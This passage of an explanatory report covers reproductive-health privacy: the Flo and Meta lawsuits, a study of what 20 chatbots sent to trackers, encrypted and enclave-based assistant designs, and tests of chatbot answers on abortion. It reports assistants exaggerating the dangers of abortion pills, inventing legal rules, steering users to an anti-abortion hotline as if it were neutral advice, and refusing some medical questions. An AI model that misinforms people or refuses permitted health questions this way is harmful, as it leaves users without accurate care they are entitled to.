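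The successful claim against Meta came under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1960s eavesdropping law that forbids recording a confidential communication without the consent of everyone taking part. The jury took about three hours to find that Meta had violated it.

As part of its defense, Meta said that its contracts prohibit developers from sending health data, and it blamed any transfers on developers who broke them, according to HIPAA Journal. But a Meta privacy manager testified that he had known since 2016 that the kit might pick up health information. Although Meta could have cut off health apps, it began restricting health data only some months after Flo stopped sending it. Donato held that the jury could give more weight to this conduct than to the contracts.

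Meta also argued that the answers weren't confidential, because users knew Flo was storing them. Donato rejected this, reasoning that a user who expects the app to keep her answers hasn't agreed to let an outsider listen in. The same reasoning would help Leah, who knows that the AI company stores her chat but has no reason to expect an advertising firm to receive it. Donato also accepted that a tap on a survey button was part of a communication, so a typed question to an assistant should easily qualify. This is one trial judge's view, and Meta was preparing an appeal in September 2025 (Grande, 2025, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*).

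The Act sets damages at $5,000 per violation, whether or not the victim can prove financial loss. The users' lawyers told Donato there might be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At one violation each, damages would total $8 billion. The court doesn't appear to have set an amount yet. In March 2026 Meta could still owe billions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo Privacy Plaintiffs Want Meta’s Help Contacting Class* (2026).

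The settlements are much smaller. The class has roughly 12 million members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App’s $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026), so the $59.5 million would pay each member less than $5 if all of them claimed. Donato said on 29 October 2026 that he would approve the deal, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Meta may face similar trials over other health data. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* describes a ruling that lets four classes of Facebook users sue together over tracking code on healthcare providers' websites.

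### Premom and the FTC's breach rule

In May 2023 the FTC brought a case against Easy Healthcare, the Illinois company behind the ovulation tracker Premom. The agency alleged that Premom had used descriptive event names to pass health information to Google and AppsFlyer, much as Flo had done, and had sent location data and device identifiers to two Chinese analytics firms. Easy Healthcare paid a $100,000 penalty, plus $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia. It also accepted a permanent ban on sharing users' health data for advertising.

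Unlike the Flo settlement, this case relied on the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover to tell users when somebody obtains their data without permission. In 2021 the FTC announced that breaches under the rule include a company's own unauthorised sharing as well as hacking.

Whether the rule covers an AI assistant may depend on the assistant's features. The rule applies to electronic health records that can draw on several sources, which plausibly describes the ChatGPT feature that combines a clinic's records with Apple Health. It is less clear whether the rule covers a conversation like Leah's, which has nothing connected to it.

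### What people feared after Dobbs

After the Dobbs decision, posts urging women to delete their period apps spread quickly on social media. People feared that prosecutors would use the apps to find women whose periods had stopped and then started again. Some users moved to Stardust, a small app that promised end-to-end encryption and briefly topped Apple's download chart. Reporters then found that its privacy policy allowed it to give data to the police even when the law didn't require it, and that the app was sending users' phone numbers to an analytics firm.

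Deleting an app removes it from the phone, but the company may keep the account and its history until the user asks it to delete them.

Companies replied with several technical measures, each of which protects against a different danger.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous mode (Flo, from September 2022) | A legal demand that names a person | The app on her phone, and any entry that gives away who she is |
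| Storage only on the phone (Euki, Drip) | Any demand to the company, and leaks from its servers | The phone and its backups |
| Storage in Europe (Clue, based in Berlin) | Some American demands, and some uses for advertising | The phone, and demands from European authorities |

Flo's anonymous mode removes the user's name and email address from her record. It also hides her IP address, using a method called Oblivious HTTP. Her phone encrypts each message and sends it to an intermediary, which can see the IP address but can't read the message. The intermediary forwards it to Flo, which can read the message but can't see where it came from. This protection works only if Flo and the intermediary don't combine what they know. However, a woman who loses her phone may lose her history if Flo can't tell which record is hers.

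No publicly known American prosecution has relied on records from a period-tracking company. As with chatbot logs, this is weak evidence that police aren't interested in such records, and the British police guidance on pregnancy loss does mention health apps.

Prosecutors may not have bothered to seek app data because a late period proves very little. Stress, illness or a forgotten entry can explain it, and in the known cases police learned much more from hospitals, messages and the women themselves. In the best-known example of an American official tracking periods, the dates came from the records of a Planned Parenthood clinic, which the state was entitled to inspect, rather than from an app. Missouri's health director testified in 2019 that his department had kept a spreadsheet of patients' menstrual dates to look for failed abortions.

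Advertisers, however, have used data about people seeking abortions. In February 2024, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon reported that an anti-abortion campaign had bought phone location data to target ads at people who had visited any of about 600 Planned Parenthood sites. So far, the better-documented harms from commercial tracking have been unwanted sharing and targeted messages, and the prosecutions people feared have not appeared.

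### What 20 chatbots sent to other companies

AI websites use code closely similar to most of the code that caused trouble for Flo. In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, opened a new account with each of 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the Chrome browser sent. They searched the traffic for the question, the chat's title and web address, and the tester's name and email, including encoded and scrambled versions.

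Seventeen of the chatbots contacted at least one outside company, and 15 shared the chat's web address or its identifier, a unique code that is usually part of that address. Three sent readable text from the conversation, including parts of the assistant's reply, to Microsoft Clarity, a *session replay* service that records what appears on a page so the site's owner can see how people use it. Clarity also received the tester's name and email from these three because the page displayed them.

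The three were Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, which are much less well known than ChatGPT or Claude. Better-known assistants leaked less data, but they leaked it through features most users wouldn't think of as tracking.

Several chatbots put words from the question in the page title shown on the browser tab, and analytics and advertising code often reports the title of the page it runs on. Kimi's titles went to Google's advertising system, and Claude's went to Intercom, which supplies the customer-support window. Intercom also received the tester's name and email as soon as the page loaded, without the tester clicking on the support window. One company could therefore get both a word like "pregnancy" and the name of the person who typed it.

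A chat's web address contains no words from the conversation, but it identifies that exact conversation. If the user has made the chat shareable, the address may lead straight to the text. Even if the chat is private, police who obtained the address from an advertising firm could name the conversation in a warrant to the AI company.

Genspark displayed an embedded Google map by putting the user's whole question into the map's web address. This sent the question to Google, which might also have been able to identify the user if she was logged in to a Google account.

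Gemini and Meta AI are among the three chatbots that contacted no outside company, but their owners are two of the largest advertising companies in the world. Gemini sent the page title to Google Analytics, which counts as internal traffic because Google owns both. The count of 15 appears to include Gemini, so 14 may be a fairer count of the chatbots that sent identifiers outside their own company.

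In other ways the study probably undercounts. It covers one question on each website and doesn't test the phone apps. A browser recording can't show what a company later forwards from its own servers. ChatGPT sent some analytics data to its own web address in a format that matches two outside vendors, Datadog and Statsig, but the researchers couldn't see whether the data went any further.

They repeated the test in the private mode of the seven chatbots that had one. Five still contacted outside companies (only Datadog, Google and the mapping firm Mapbox), but none exposed the conversation or the tester's identity to them. A temporary chat therefore gives Leah some protection from tracking as well as earlier deletion. But the notices shown when a user opens a private chat mainly cover retention, training and personalisation, and don't present it as a protection against tracking. A company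 could therefore add tracking to its private mode without contradicting its notice.

Jazlan and colleagues think that most of the leaks come from choices that companies could easily change:

- Keep the user's words out of page titles, and strip the chat identifier from any address that outside code reports.
- Work out the location for a map on the company's own servers, and send the map service only the coordinates.
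- Keep session replay off pages where people are logged in, or at least mask the conversation and account details.
- Stop attaching personal details to error reports. Character.AI's reports carried the user's email address and told the vendor to record her IP address.

A neutral title would make the right tab slightly harder to find among twenty, but it would also keep the subject of Leah's chat off the screen when somebody walks past, so some users might prefer it.

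Few users could have learned any of this from the privacy policies. Eight of the 20 policies described only general categories of recipients. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn each named some of the companies that receive data but left out Clarity, the company that received the text.

### Advertising in assistants

ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have both introduced advertising, which gives AI companies a new reason to measure what their users do. Advertisers want to reach likely buyers and to know which of them bought after seeing the advertisement. Tracking those purchases usually requires a way to recognise the same person on the AI company's site and the advertiser's, which was the purpose of the identifiers in Flo.

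When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that ads wouldn't appear near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics, and that advertisers wouldn't see users' conversations. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, but said it would exclude several subjects, including health. Both rules would protect Leah while she asks about bleeding.

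The lessons from period-tracking apps are less useful for related questions, such as those about travel. Suppose a woman who has asked an assistant about abortion asks the next morning for a cheap hotel in Carbondale, a small city in southern Illinois that many abortion patients from neighbouring states visit. A hotel would happily pay to appear beside the answer. If she clicks, the hotel learns that she came from an assistant, and perhaps which ad campaign brought her. Its booking record could become evidence of the trip even if the hotel doesn't know about the abortion.

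A rule about where advertisements appear doesn't cover everything OpenAI does with the conversation. A more complete rule would also require the company to delete the label that marks a chat as health-related, keep health chats out of the data that selects later advertisements, and keep outside measurement code off conversation pages. OpenAI could do all of this and still advertise in chats about recipes or running shoes.

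### Applying this to AI companies

Flo decided which events to log, but Facebook's kit added the identifiers automatically. A company can therefore break a privacy promise without anybody deciding to, especially if the people who write the policy never look at the traffic. The Davis test needs only a browser and a new account. An AI company could run it on every release, on its website and in its phone apps, and compare the recipients it finds with those listed in its policy.

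Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, makes such mistakes more expensive. With some exceptions, a company needs a person's consent to share her health data for anything beyond the service she asked for, and she can sue if it doesn't get that consent. The Act expressly covers reproductive health data and health information that a company infers. An AI company that sent page titles containing "pregnancy" to a support vendor would probably argue that the vendor was only processing data on its behalf, which the Act allows under a suitable contract. That argument would be much weaker if the titles went to an advertising network that uses data for its own purposes.

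Each third party that receives chat data can also be subpoenaed. If Leah deletes her chat on day 10, OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to OpenAI's copy, while an outside vendor follows its own schedule. The vendor may have no policy of requiring a warrant, and little reason to fight a demand for the data of someone who isn't its customer. It is also less clear that the Stored Communications Act protects the vendor's copy, because Leah dealt with the AI company, so a civil litigant who knew about the vendor could try to subpoena it. Because a published list of vendors helps him as well as the user, AI companies have a reason to share data with fewer vendors, but not to hide the list.

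Storing data abroad complicates legal demands for it but does not determine who can make them. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require a service under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the servers are. Moving Leah's chat to a data centre in Frankfurt would therefore do almost nothing to keep it from a Texas detective who serves OpenAI with a valid warrant.

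A European company with no American operations is better placed to resist American demands for data. After Dobbs, Clue told its users that it would refuse American demands for their health data. The GDPR restricts transfers made only because a foreign court has ordered them. An official request through a treaty would go to European authorities, who may refuse to help investigate something that isn't a crime in their own country. But a company that sells to Americans can still come under American jurisdiction. Flo, which is based in London, spent more than four years defending a class action in San Francisco.

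### Where the comparison fails

A period app mostly stores answers to questions that its designers wrote, so they can list every field and remove the ones the app doesn't need. An assistant's designers can't do that, because users may type anything. Leah could mention her reasons, her sister's name, the clinic's address and her worries about the law without being asked.

The measures that worked for period apps are harder to apply to AI assistants. Without a name or an email address, a Flo record is a series of dates that thousands of women might share, but Leah's conversation may still identify her within a few lines. Predicting a period takes simple arithmetic, so an app can do it entirely on the phone, whereas the strongest AI models need far more computing power than a phone has.

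Connecting a health app to an AI assistant can also undo the app's privacy protections. Apple Health can store menstrual records on the phone and back them up in a form that Apple can't read, if the user has the right security settings. If she connects Apple Health to an assistant and the connection includes those records, the AI company gets a copy it can read.

The lack of known prosecutions is also less reassuring for chats than for period apps. Prosecutors have already used searches and private messages in pregnancy cases, and Leah's three questions look much more like those records than like a calendar with a missing entry.

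## Running an assistant without readable records

OpenAI encrypts Leah's ChatGPT questions in transit and on its disks, but it holds the keys, so it can read the questions and hand them over under a warrant. A company can break a promise to delete chats sooner, and a court order can override it. Some assistants avoid this problem because the company never receives readable text, or can read it only for the seconds it takes to answer. None of these designs protects a conversation that is still on Leah's phone when police unlock it.

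### Models on the user's own device

Leah could download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and run it offline. Her questions would stay on the device. A warrant to the model's maker would produce, at most, a record that somebody had downloaded it.

A woman who runs a model on her own laptop or phone would get worse medical answers. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The larger model, which needs a data-centre chip, scored about 58%, close to the 60% of o3, then one of the company's strongest models. The smaller one, which fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, scored about 43%. On the hardest conversations, the larger model scored 30% and the smaller one 11%. Most phones can run only much smaller models, so the gap is probably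 wider on a phone. Both small and large models have improved since.

An offline model also has no information from after its training. It would answer Leah's question about travel with the limits as they stood months or years ago. If she let it search the web, her query would leave the phone. The question about bleeding suits a small model better, because the warning signs rarely change. An app could store a leaflet written by clinicians and use the model only to find the right passage.

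*Position* (2025), a paper on AI privacy by Mireshghallah and Li, lists hybrid designs among the measures that already work. In Leah's case, a model on her phone could work out how many weeks pregnant she is and ask a server only for the abortion limits in nearby states, which any student or journalist might ask about.

### Zero retention and relays

Under a *zero-retention* agreement, an AI company processes a business customer's text on its own servers and discards it after replying. The company holds the encryption keys and could read the text while processing it, so the protection depends on the contract. That protection has held up in one serious test, when the 2025 order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats exempted business customers with these agreements, as Mireshghallah and Li point out.

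Zero retention by the AI provider can leave the record with someone else. If Leah's telehealth clinic runs an assistant through such a provider, the clinic may keep the transcript in her file, and police would send their warrant to the clinic.

Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, offers the public something similar. It passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others after removing the user's IP address, so each question appears to come from DuckDuckGo. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the model companies agree to delete the text at once, with some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic may hold a chat in short-term memory for up to an hour, and Anthropic may keep one longer where the law requires it or to combat malicious use. DuckDuckGo doesn't store chats by default. Duck.ai was also the third of the chatbots that contacted no outside company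 in the tests by Jazlan and colleagues.

A detective who asked OpenAI for Leah's account would find that she doesn't have one. Even if he had her exact words, the trail would lead to DuckDuckGo and probably stop there. The relay has several weak points, though:

- DuckDuckGo receives both her IP address and her words, so one company could link them if a court ordered it to start recording.
- Leah's own words may still identify her.
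- The service saves recent chats on the device unless the user opts out, under DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*.
- If she uploads a photo of the pill packet, an outside firm scans it for child sexual abuse material. The firm doesn't get her IP address or keep the photo unless its software flags it.

DuckDuckGo also sorts a random sample of messages into about 40 broad topics, such as health questions. It keeps the topic, hour and approximate country, but discards the message and stores no identifier. A label as broad as "health" that isn't linked to a person is almost harmless, unlike an "abortion" tag on an account.

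### History that only the user can unlock

Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, keeps a searchable chat history that Proton can't read. According to Proton's *Lumo security model*, the app encrypts each conversation with a separate key, encrypts those keys with a master key, and locks the master key with a key pair that only the user's password opens. Proton stores the encrypted result. A user who forgets her password and hasn't set up a way to recover her data loses the history.

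Lumo's model has to read a question to answer it. In theory, *homomorphic encryption* would let a computer work on text without decrypting it, but Proton says experiments have taken more than a day to produce a reply. The app therefore encrypts each message so that only the server running the model can open it, and Proton's other machines pass it along unread. The server keeps nothing afterwards, so Leah's app has to send the whole conversation again with each follow-up.

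A legal demand to Proton could yield a user's email address, the last four digits of her card and an unreadable chat history. She can avoid the card record by paying in cash or Bitcoin. Under Proton's *Lumo Privacy Policy* (2026), the company discloses user data only on a binding request from the German authorities, which should slow a Texas prosecutor but may not stop him. Encrypting messages did not hide who owned one activist's email account. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Proton Mail is not for anonymity* relays a report that Proton gave data about the account to Swiss authorities, who assisted the FBI.

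The optional web search sends a simplified version of Leah's question to another company. The larger weakness is that Proton controls the server, and anyone who changed its software could copy new questions as they arrived. The app's code is open for inspection, but Leah's phone cannot check what software the server is running.

### One request through confidential computing

*Confidential computing* is meant to supply that check. The processor encrypts the memory of a single program, called an *enclave* or trusted execution environment, so that the owner of the machine can't read it. WhatsApp's Private Processing uses it to summarise unread messages. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that not even Meta or WhatsApp can access those messages. If Leah asked for a summary of a long thread in which friends had been advising her about pills, that promise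 would cover the messages in the thread.

1. Her phone obtains an anonymous token, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose.
2. It contacts Meta over Oblivious HTTP, the method behind Flo's anonymous mode, through a relay run by another company, Fastly.
3. The enclave sends back a signed report. When the server started, its processor computed a *hash* of the software it was loading, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. It signed the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report also contains an encryption key created inside the enclave.
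4. The phone verifies the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log kept by a third company, Cloudflare. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the messages so that only this enclave can open them.
6. The enclave decrypts them, runs the model, encrypts the summary for Leah's phone and discards everything.

Steps 3 and 4, called *remote attestation*, show the phone which software is running, but somebody still has to read that software and confirm that it discards the messages. The log also makes secret changes harder. If a court ordered Meta to copy Leah's messages, Meta would need a different build, and the new build's fingerprint would have to appear in the log, which outsiders watch.

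A warrant served on Meta should therefore produce her WhatsApp account records but no messages. Fastly might have her IP address, but nothing that connects it to a topic.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, works in much the same way. Apple publishes every production build to a log, a practice the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) approves of. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the Signal messaging app, applies the idea to general conversation. Goodin (2026) describes Confer as fully open source, with strong assurances that neither Confer nor the police can read the chats. According to *Confer*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, free users got 20 messages a day and a basic model, while the paid plan was about $35 a month, which one member found a bit expensive.

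The encryption adds little delay. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a similar protocol on an Nvidia chip and found the slowdown negligible with a reasonably large model. AI companies also have their own reason to adopt it, since an enclave can protect a valuable model from thieves as well as a customer's data from the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the two as parts of one problem.

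For now, a user may have to choose between the strongest model and the strongest protection. Duck.ai runs two open-weight models in enclaves operated by the company Tinfoil, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's models come only with the promise to delete. One of the enclave models is the larger gpt-oss, which may answer Leah's second question nearly as well.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security firm NCC Group, which spent 115 person-days examining WhatsApp's AI system in the first half of 2025. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the auditors found strong privacy protection but warned of critical dependencies and remaining points of attack. Fastly and Cloudflare are among the companies the system relies on.

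A second firm, Trail of Bits, found more to worry about. It listed 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Two of the problems show how a system can encrypt everything correctly and still fail:

- The attestation reports had no guarantee of freshness. A phone that can't tell a new report from an old one may accept a copy of a report that was genuine last month, which could help an attacker pose as the enclave.
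- Meta could have used changes of encryption key to identify people. If one user receives a key that nobody else has, any request encrypted with it must be hers, whatever the relay hides.

The second flaw is more relevant to legal demands, because a court that wanted one woman's requests singled out would need a method like it. Trail of Bits says in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised its privacy model. It also warns more generally about "unmeasured" inputs. If a settings file affects how the server behaves but isn't part of the fingerprint, someone can change that behaviour and the phone's check will still pass.

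The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. The equipment costs under $1,000. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their chips defend against. This matters because the company that owns the servers has physical access to them, and the enclave is supposed to keep that company out.

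The Unmitigated Risk essay, whose author believes in enclave technology, concludes that the record of vulnerabilities in enclaves grows every year. Even so, breaking into its own chips to read Leah's messages would be a much more drastic step for a company than searching a database, and it wouldn't recover last month's messages if the enclave had discarded them.

### Chatbots built for reproductive health

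Charley, a nonprofit chatbot launched in 2023 to help people find an abortion, limits what users can disclose. Its founders include Cecile Richards, a former president of Planned Parenthood. Users choose from prewritten prompts instead of typing questions, as Fox News' *Abortion chatbot Charley helps women end pregnancies* explains. They give a zip code and either the date of their last period or a range of weeks. Charley replies with clinics, costs, ways to get pills and sources of financial help.

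This suits Leah's first question well. She can't mention her sister or the website that sent the pills, because there is nowhere to enter them. The few facts that remain are still sensitive. A log showing a Texas zip code, a last period 13 weeks ago and a request for pills would reveal more about an abortion than most of a rambling chat with ChatGPT. But it would be weak proof, because a tester's answers would look the same as a patient's. For POPSUGAR's *Can a Chatbot Help People Access Abortion Care?*, a reporter posed as a woman 13 weeks pregnant in El Paso.

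It is harder to establish how long Charley keeps such a log. Co-founder Tom Subak told Karlis (2024, *Reproductive rights are under attack using online data*) that partners in Ireland and Germany briefly held small amounts of data. Charley's director told POPSUGAR that Charley was exceedingly unlikely to have anything to hand over if subpoenaed.

An undated copy of Charley's privacy statement is less reassuring. The nonprofit keeps an encrypted backup of the chat history and IP address for an unspecified "limited period" before deleting them, and may keep data longer during extended investigations. It may disclose a user's health information in response to a subpoena. Under one clause, Charley would ask Colorado users for consent again if it still had the date of their last period after 24 months. Much of this reads like a lawyer's template, and Charley's actual practice may be more protective.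 A written limit of a few days would remove the uncertainty about how long it keeps the data.

Planned Parenthood's Roo, a sexual health chatbot aimed at teenagers, lets people type their questions. Software looks for keywords in the question and returns an answer prewritten by the organisation's staff. If nothing fits, Roo offers a live chat with a health educator. It handled about 640,000 sessions in 2023, according to *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (2026). Fifteen teenagers tried Roo over a week for that study and complained that it had no buttons on miscarriage and often didn't reply to moderately detailed questions.

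Planned Parenthood's chatbot Roo picks its answers from a fixed library, which keeps it from inventing medical advice. It doesn't ask follow-up questions the way ChatGPT does, so users have less reason to elaborate. But a teenager can still type her whole story, and Planned Parenthood uses data from Roo to decide which answers to add.

Mozilla Foundation's *Privacy Review* tested Roo through Spot On, Planned Parenthood's period-tracking app. Opening Roo loaded trackers from Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Pinterest and others, which received the time of the visit and identifiers for it. The tester didn't see the questions themselves leak. When someone searched for an abortion in the app's clinic finder, however, it sent her city, her age and the date of her last period to a web analytics company. An organisation that supports abortion rights can leak as much as a commercial one if it leaves ordinary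 marketing code on its pages.

### Objections to keeping nothing

People who want chats kept for safety reasons point out that a company can't investigate threats it never sees. Software inside an enclave, or on the phone, can still refuse a dangerous request as it arrives, but the company loses human review and the chance to connect questions asked weeks apart. Police would add that a judge's warrant ought to produce evidence, particularly against a seller of counterfeit pills. They could still investigate his phone, payments and customers, but they would lose a source of evidence they could search without alerting him.

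A company that can't read a user's messages can't send help if she stops replying while describing a haemorrhage. General-purpose assistants don't normally call ambulances anyway, and some users would be afraid of one that did, because several of the women whom police investigated came to their attention through an emergency call. The assistant therefore has to tell her at once that the bleeding is dangerous and whom to call, which it can do without storing a record.

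Charley's users have to start the conversation again whenever they close the window, which is a real drawback. Other assistants can avoid this. Proton's Lumo can draw on earlier chats and files within an encrypted project, according to Help Net Security's *Proton expands Lumo AI assistant with encrypted, project-based workspaces*, so a woman could keep a week's record of her bleeding without letting Proton read it.

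The most difficult objection is that evidence would be lost. In 2024 a Houston lawyer pleaded guilty after putting abortion medication in his wife's drinks. If a man like him had asked an assistant about doses and then wiped his phone, these designs would protect him and hurt his victim's case. A woman with a saved history can produce her chats to defend herself or to sue over bad advice, but if she dies, her family may not be able to unlock them. The company could have its server sign each reply, so that a copy on her phone would prove what the assistant had told her. Signed replies wouldn't help a victim like the Houston lawyer's wife, and a company that adopts these designs should accept that some such cases will go unsolved.

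The table compares what each design leaves for a legal demand to the company, assuming that it works as described.

| Design | Where the text is readable | Who can read the saved history | What a warrant to the company yields | What the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model on the device | Only on the device | Whoever unlocks the device | At most, a download record | Medical accuracy, current law |
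| Zero retention for a business | The AI company's servers, briefly | The business, if it keeps a copy | Business account records, no chats | Little, but individuals rarely get it |
| Relay (Duck.ai) | DuckDuckGo's and the model company's servers, briefly | Whoever unlocks the device | Normally no chats; perhaps a copy less than an hour old | History on other devices, unless she turns on encrypted backup |
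| Encrypted history (Lumo) | Proton's model server, briefly | The user, with her password | Email address, some payment details, unreadable history | The strongest models; her history if she loses the password |
| Confidential computing (Private Processing, Private Cloud Compute, Confer) | Inside the enclave, briefly | The user, where the service saves one | Account records | Often the strongest models; human help with abuse |
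| Scripted chatbot (Charley) | Charley's servers | Charley, until it deletes the backup | IP address, zip code, last period and choices, if not yet deleted | Any question outside the script |
| Typed questions, fixed answers (Roo) | Planned Parenthood's servers | Planned Parenthood, for whatever it keeps | Possibly the questions, with technical data about the visit | Detailed or unusual answers |

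## Answering reproductive health questions well while collecting little

Deletion schedules and encryption limit what remains after Leah has asked her questions. They don't help her if the answer is wrong, and they don't stop the assistant from asking for ten details when it needs one.

### Early tests of accuracy

The first published tests used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT until 2024. In *Automating untruths*, McMahon and McMahon (2024) asked it 65 questions about self-managed medication abortion, in which someone takes the pills without a clinician's direct supervision. The model mostly described the pills correctly, including the two standard regimens and the normal side effects, but it repeatedly and wrongly called self-management dangerous. Research cited in the paper found that self-managed abortion with both drugs works about 96% of the time, and that fewer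 than 1% of people have a serious complication. ChatGPT also falsely claimed that the pills could lead to an ectopic pregnancy.

The study reports no error rate, because the researchers looked for themes in about 11,000 words of output and did not score each answer. Its main finding still matters, because a cautious company might deliberately exaggerate the danger of the pills. McMahon and McMahon argue that frightening people away from pills can push them towards poisons or physical injury.

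Mediboina, Badam and Chodavarapu (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Information on Medication Abortion*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini, the same 14 questions in October 2023 and scored the answers' accuracy from 1 to 6. ChatGPT averaged 5.26 and Bard 4.5, but Bard's average includes zeros for two questions it never answered. Without those zeros, Bard averaged 5.25, so the two were about equally accurate when they answered.

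Bard wouldn't answer some questions, including what to do about a fever after misoprostol. ChatGPT answered that one but wrongly called fever abnormal. A mild fever on the first day is common, but one that lasts longer can mean infection. Both assistants suggested taking a home pregnancy test within about a week to check that the pills had worked. The test can stay positive for weeks after a successful abortion, so the usual advice is to wait at least four weeks.

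The results for contraception were worse. In *Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health* (Burns, Bakaj and colleagues, 2024), a gynaecologist judged GPT-3.5's answers about a missed contraceptive pill less accurate than Google's search results. The answers averaged 177 words and were written at a college reading level. They also differed between the four people whose accounts the researchers used, and the shortest went to a 76-year-old with only elementary schooling whose first language wasn't English. With only four accounts, the study can't show whether ChatGPT was adapting to the person or varying at random.

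### Newer models

Tests of newer models have mostly covered abortion, and most are small. In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash six questions about the law in Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, three times each. Of the 108 long answers, 34% contained something false or misleading and 45% left out relevant rules.

New Jersey, which has no gestational limit or waiting period, had the most incorrect answers. In one, ChatGPT invented a mandatory 24-hour wait. Pennsylvania and Alabama have more rules, and most of the answers about them were incomplete. So an assistant could tell someone in Leah's position that a state she might travel to is stricter than it is. Both models are now old, and newer ones that search the web should do better, but the study is a good reason for an assistant to link to its source on any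 point of law.

Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* (2025) describes the watchdog group's August 2025 test of five assistants on what happens when someone changes her mind after taking mifepristone, the first abortion drug. Some anti-abortion doctors offer the hormone progesterone to "reverse" mifepristone. A 2023 review, based mostly on poor data, found that pregnancies weren't significantly more likely to continue with progesterone than after mifepristone alone. Researchers stopped a 2020 trial after three women haemorrhaged. Two had received a placebo, so the danger may come from taking mifepristone without the misoprostol that normally follows.

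The group asked ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity two questions each. Seven of the ten answers gave the number of a hotline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation, and in five it was the only number. Meta AI attributed the number to an association that doesn't exist. Ten answers are too few for a reliable rate. The questions also use language like that of the hotline's supporters, though a worried woman might well use the same words.

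Referrals are also a privacy problem. *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia*, an abortion-rights newsletter, accuses Heartbeat of collecting and sharing women's health data. If an assistant had asked Leah for no information but sent her to a hotline that asked for her whole story, it would have done very little to protect her.

Tests in Europe found similar referrals in 2026. openDemocracy's *AI, Abortions and India's Cockroach Party* (2026) describes how journalists used three fictional personas to ask four leading chatbots about an unexpected pregnancy. All four promoted information from an anti-abortion counselling service. In September, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported that at least one query in four produced a link to an anti-abortion website (Moore, 2026, *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister*). The two reports may rest on the same tests, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

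Linking to such a service can be reasonable, since someone who is undecided may want one, but presenting it as neutral medical advice is an error.

Campaign for Accountability's explanation is that assistants repeat what is most common online, where hundreds of anti-abortion pregnancy centres promote abortion pill reversal. Abortion-rights groups are now trying to influence the assistants' answers too. In Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* (2026), Amy Merrill of Plan C, which publishes information about abortion pills, complains that some assistants treat "abortion is banned in Texas" as meaning that nobody there can get an abortion in any form. Rebecca Nall, who runs the clinic directory I Need an A, has changed the wording on her site and says the answers are getting better.

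This may explain why both sides of the abortion debate complain about ChatGPT. If/When/How, a legal group that runs a free helpline on reproductive rights, asked ChatGPT how to get an abortion in Texas and was referred to an anti-abortion pregnancy center. In *Read ChatGPT’s Chilling Instructions To Young Girl Seeking Covert Abortion*, published on a conservative news site, Le Mahieu (2025) objected that ChatGPT disparaged those centers and helped a supposed minor get pills without her parents' knowledge. ChatGPT's answer probably depends on how people phrase the question and which websites use similar words.

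An incomplete answer can do as much harm as a false one. Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute told Salon that someone in Louisiana could still travel to Florida or Georgia for an abortion before six weeks, but that a misleading answer could make her miss the cutoff and have to go much farther.

### Refusals

Outright refusals of general medical questions have almost disappeared. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 2% in Zulu and none in English. The questions weren't specific to abortion. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained nothing of substance, so a vague paragraph ending in "see a doctor" would have counted as an answer.

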